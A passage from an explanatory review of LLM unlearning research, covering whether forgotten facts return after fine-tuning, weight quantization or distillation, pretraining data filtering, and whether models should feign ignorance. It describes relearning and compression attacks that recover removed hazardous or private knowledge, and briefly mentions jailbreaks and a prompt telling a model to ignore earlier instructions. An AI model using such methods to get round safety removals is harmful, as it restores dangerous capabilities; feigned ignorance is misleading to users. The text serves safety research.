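*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches largely agree here, since Anthropic's requirement that Claude be open about what it can't help with also favours declining over feigning ignorance. Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

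The hard cases arise when the user's understanding is uncertain or changes. Someone may meet a character on a website without realising that a general-purpose model is playing it. A user may also step out of the story and ask again, this time in earnest, whether the system can write code. This question has a different purpose from the follow-up in Gu and colleagues' test. A model playing Beethoven that still denied any knowledge of programming would score well for consistency, but it would now be misleading the user. The performance defence requires a model to detect this change and drop the pretence, and none of the tests of repeated questions described here measures whether it does.

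The defence is weakest for hazardous knowledge, since a user who asks about a virus has not agreed to let the model pretend. The model could instead say "I can't help with questions about this", which is true whether or not the unlearning worked. That is a considerable advantage when developers can't be sure that the knowledge is gone. A developer might still argue that "I don't know" discourages attackers, whereas they can infer from "I won't tell you" that there is something to extract, but they can't infer that from "I can't help with questions about this" either.

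Privacy is a better argument for feigned ignorance. If a model declines to discuss one private person but answers questions about that person's neighbours, the refusal suggests that someone asked for a deletion. Saying "I don't know" would hide this. A company could protect the person without a false statement by having the model decline questions about all private individuals, but the model would then also withhold harmless information that nobody had asked the company to remove.

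## Whether forgotten knowledge returns after further training

A model can output "I don't know" every time a user asks about a fact and still store that fact in its weights. Further training reveals more than further questions do, because a short round of fine-tuning often restores knowledge that seemed lost. This effect, called relearning, is hard to interpret when the new training text contains the forgotten facts, because the model may be learning them again from that text.

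### Teaching some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the rest.

Suppose a model knows the birth years of 100 invented composers and a developer makes it forget them all. On questions with four options, its score falls from 95 percent to about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. A tester picks 80 of the composers at random, fine-tunes the model on their birth years, and asks about the other 20. Suppose the unlearned model gets 18 right, when a model that had never heard of any of the composers would get about 5.

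A model can't work out the other 20 birth years from the 80, and one that guessed would get at least 18 right about once in 600 million tries. The answers must therefore have survived in the weights. Unlearning probably gave the model a general tendency to avoid these birth years, and training on 80 of them removed the tendency for all 100.

A low score proves less than a high one because, as Deeb and Roger point out, if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. The facts also have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model with the rest. To check this for a set of randomly generated birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of them, and it reached at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones. The test doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent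 facts.

Their definition of removal is strict. If θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterwards, and Y for the answer to a question, the information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dates from 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

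### How much came back

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They made it forget the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from several subjects, or WMDP questions about hazardous science, then retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on other material. The result is a recovery rate:

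recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method. That somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing contributes to the scores of both the original and the retrained model. If the original model scored 60 percent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent means the unlearned model scored about 53 percent after retraining. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing leaves 28 points out of 35, or roughly 80 percent of the knowledge. Retraining brought back many of the forgotten years even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent.

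The random birthdays were an exception, which Llama had learned through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. Their recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. Facts learned in a brief final round of training may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Models learn TOFU's facts about invented authors in such a round, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would work on a real book.

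Newer methods have reduced recovery without ending it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used the same held-out test and found that adding its technique to an existing method lowered accuracy after retraining, even when both versions had forgotten equally well beforehand. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that look best before retraining tend to allow the most recovery. It also describes a result that could mislead a tester, in which retraining a Zephyr-7B model ruined by gradient ascent raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 17 percentage points. The model's general accuracy rose from 26 to 55 percent at the same time, so the retraining had partly repaired the model rather than recovered specific facts.

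### Damage that retraining can and can't undo

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether the model also loses what it should have kept. The researchers put Yi-6B, an open model, through 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly retrained it on all the forgotten text. The table gives accuracy in percent for gradient ascent at three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights.

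| Learning rate | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Forget set after retraining | Retain set after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Retraining could have retaught the forget set, so the third column of figures is weak evidence by itself. The last column is stronger evidence because the retraining used only the forgotten text, yet accuracy on the retain set rose from 6.2 to 65.0 percent at the middle learning rate. Most of that ability must have been intact while the model appeared to have lost it.

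At the highest rate, none of the forgotten knowledge returned, but the model was useless. This was predictable from the activations, which had moved about 133 units from their original position before retraining, compared with 12 and 10 at the other rates.

Developers want permanent forgetting that leaves everything else intact. Xu and colleagues never saw this in their main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They found one possible case with a method that adjusts only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and retraining raised it only to 31.5 percent. But this was a milder form of retraining that used unrelated text, and accuracy on the retain set had already dropped by 14 points, a large loss for targeted forgetting.

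### Sentence form and topic

Further training can revive a forgotten fact even when the training text doesn't contain it. Researchers had mostly attributed this to a shared topic, since text about a novel's characters can bring back a forgotten passage from the novel. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) repeated an earlier comparison but gave every retraining text the same number of training steps, and text on related topics lost most of its advantage. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry.

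They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more, and tested this on TOFU. Llama 2 7B first unlearned ten of the invented authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. The researchers then retrained the model on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born;
- questions in the same form as the test, asking for the full names of different authors.

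To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The first set scored 0.23 against the test questions, and the second scored 0.45. The table shows how often the model produced the forgotten names in one comparison.

| Retraining steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same form |
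|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The questions about the same authors had no effect, even though they included the authors' names. A model that had never trained on the ten authors stayed at zero with both sets, so it did not learn the answers from either one. Each figure is rough because the test had only about ten questions, but the contrast is large.

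TOFU's answers to these questions tend to begin with the same stock phrase about the author's full name, and unlearning lowered the probability of that phrase more than that of the name. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed them with the right name about 90 percent of the time. Training on similar sentences brings the name back by making the model more likely to produce the opening phrase again.

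The proposed remedy, syntactic diversification, uses GPT-4o to reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, which lowered the similarity from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, retraining brought back none of the names, and supplying the opening words no longer worked either. The model also forgot in fewer steps and so suffered less damage. Its average score on the authors it should have remembered was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewording, though both scores are low. Rewordings written by a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B, protected nearly as well.

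IDK tuning and DPO, which train the model to refuse, were worse than gradient ascent and NPO at keeping the names from returning. The refusal methods hid the names sooner, but retraining recovered nearly all of them within a few steps.

Sentence form probably isn't the whole explanation, because the knowledge still returned when Deeb and Roger unlearned facts written as plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions. The remedy was also tested on facts about invented authors, and Deeb and Roger found recently learned facts like these easier to remove in their birthday experiment.

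Other studies on TOFU retrain models directly on the forgotten answers, so their results are best compared with a model that never learned those answers. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or IDK tuning quickly recovered the answers. Its own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining from scratch. The method in *BLADE* (2026) leaked almost nothing before the retraining attack but was still vulnerable to it. The best result is in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), where a version of NPO that updates each weight matrix as a whole stayed close to the model that never learned the answers throughout the attack.

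### Rounding the weights

Forgotten knowledge can return without further training. Companies often compress models to run on cheaper hardware by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models unlearned with methods that protect general ability kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83 percent after compression to 4 bits per weight. With one method, compression raised a model's retained knowledge of the Harry Potter books from 13 percent to 89 percent.

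Quantization rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group. Suppose that largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.33. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the values stay different. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that when rounding erases the change in enough weights, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original.

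Unlearning usually makes small changes because large ones harm the model. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network, which reduced the problem but made results very sensitive to the settings. Newer methods do better. The forgetting in *KUDA* (2026) held up at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. The model's score fell by 5 points on questions about forgotten books but rose by 9 points, to 29, on questions about forgotten news.

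### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer who trains a new model can avoid the problem by removing the material before training, as developers of period models do with text from after the cutoff date. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with text related to biological threats. The strict version of its filter removes every document that contains at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version sends those documents to a small classifier that decides which to remove.

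O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could resist. The researchers acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms.

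Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. Its main drawback is that developers have to filter before training, so the method can't repair a finished model. The strict filter also removes harmless science, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding circuit breakers made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

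The tests used fairly weak models, which answered only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly before filtering. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

Results from 2026 support filtering, though its advantage is smaller in some cases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, undoing a filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing one that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. The gap grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) similarly aims to suppress a topic during pretraining so that the model needs more fine-tuning to learn it later.

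*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) offers an alternative for developers who can't label their data perfectly. During training, it steers unwanted knowledge into a designated part of the network, which developers can then remove. Restoring the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering, but the model had slightly worse general knowledge.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote some weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its output. Under the attack tested, the rewritten model relearned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on the material that the filtered model's data left out. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on how a model's weights are arranged. The result covers one set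 of runs with limited retraining, and it doesn't suggest that filtered models know the material.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to show how little a model's output reveals about the knowledge it retains. They trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, which represents perfect unlearning of Korean. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

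Both students learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the former bilingual model picked it up quickly, while the fresh student was about as slow as the English-only model. So two models can give practically the same answers while one still has most of a language in its weights. The experiment also casts doubt on whether the student trained by Zhong and colleagues really forgot Harry Potter. That student resisted a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions, but, like the student that relearned Korean quickly, it started as a copy of a model that had the knowledge in its weights.

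Developers have no perfectly unlearned model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues tried models unlearned with ordinary methods. Fresh students trained to imitate these teachers again relearned the forgotten knowledge much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student apparently copies the teacher's behavior without acquiring the knowledge the teacher suppresses.

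Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. A higher α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method matched training on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost, and the developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data.

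These figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma-2-2B, the method again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU, and some existing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to too little distillation, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could unlearn first at little extra cost.

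### When users can't retrain the model

A simulated Beethoven on a website or a shop's assistant doesn't need forgetting that survives retraining. Its users can't fine-tune it, and it doesn't have to lose the knowledge in the first place.

The reply is weaker when a hosted model holds dangerous or private knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, and that making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. But they object that nobody can reliably measure whether it is hard enough to reach, and that developers have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

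The company itself may also undo the forgetting by compressing the model to save money or fine-tuning it for a new product. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breakers ineffective, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company can guard against this by repeating its tests after every change. Guarding against customers is harder if the company lets them fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Yoon and colleagues note that such a service could reject data about the forgotten topic but would have trouble detecting harmless-looking sentences that merely have the same form as that data.

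O'Brien and colleagues suggest another use for filtering in hosted services. Because a filtered model can work with information in its prompt, a company could connect it to a restricted database for approved researchers and withhold that access from everyone else.

Whether forgetting lasts also matters for honesty. When a company tells someone it has removed their data from a model, it is making a claim about the weights. That claim is false if retraining on other people's records would bring the person's details back, even if no outsider has the access to check.
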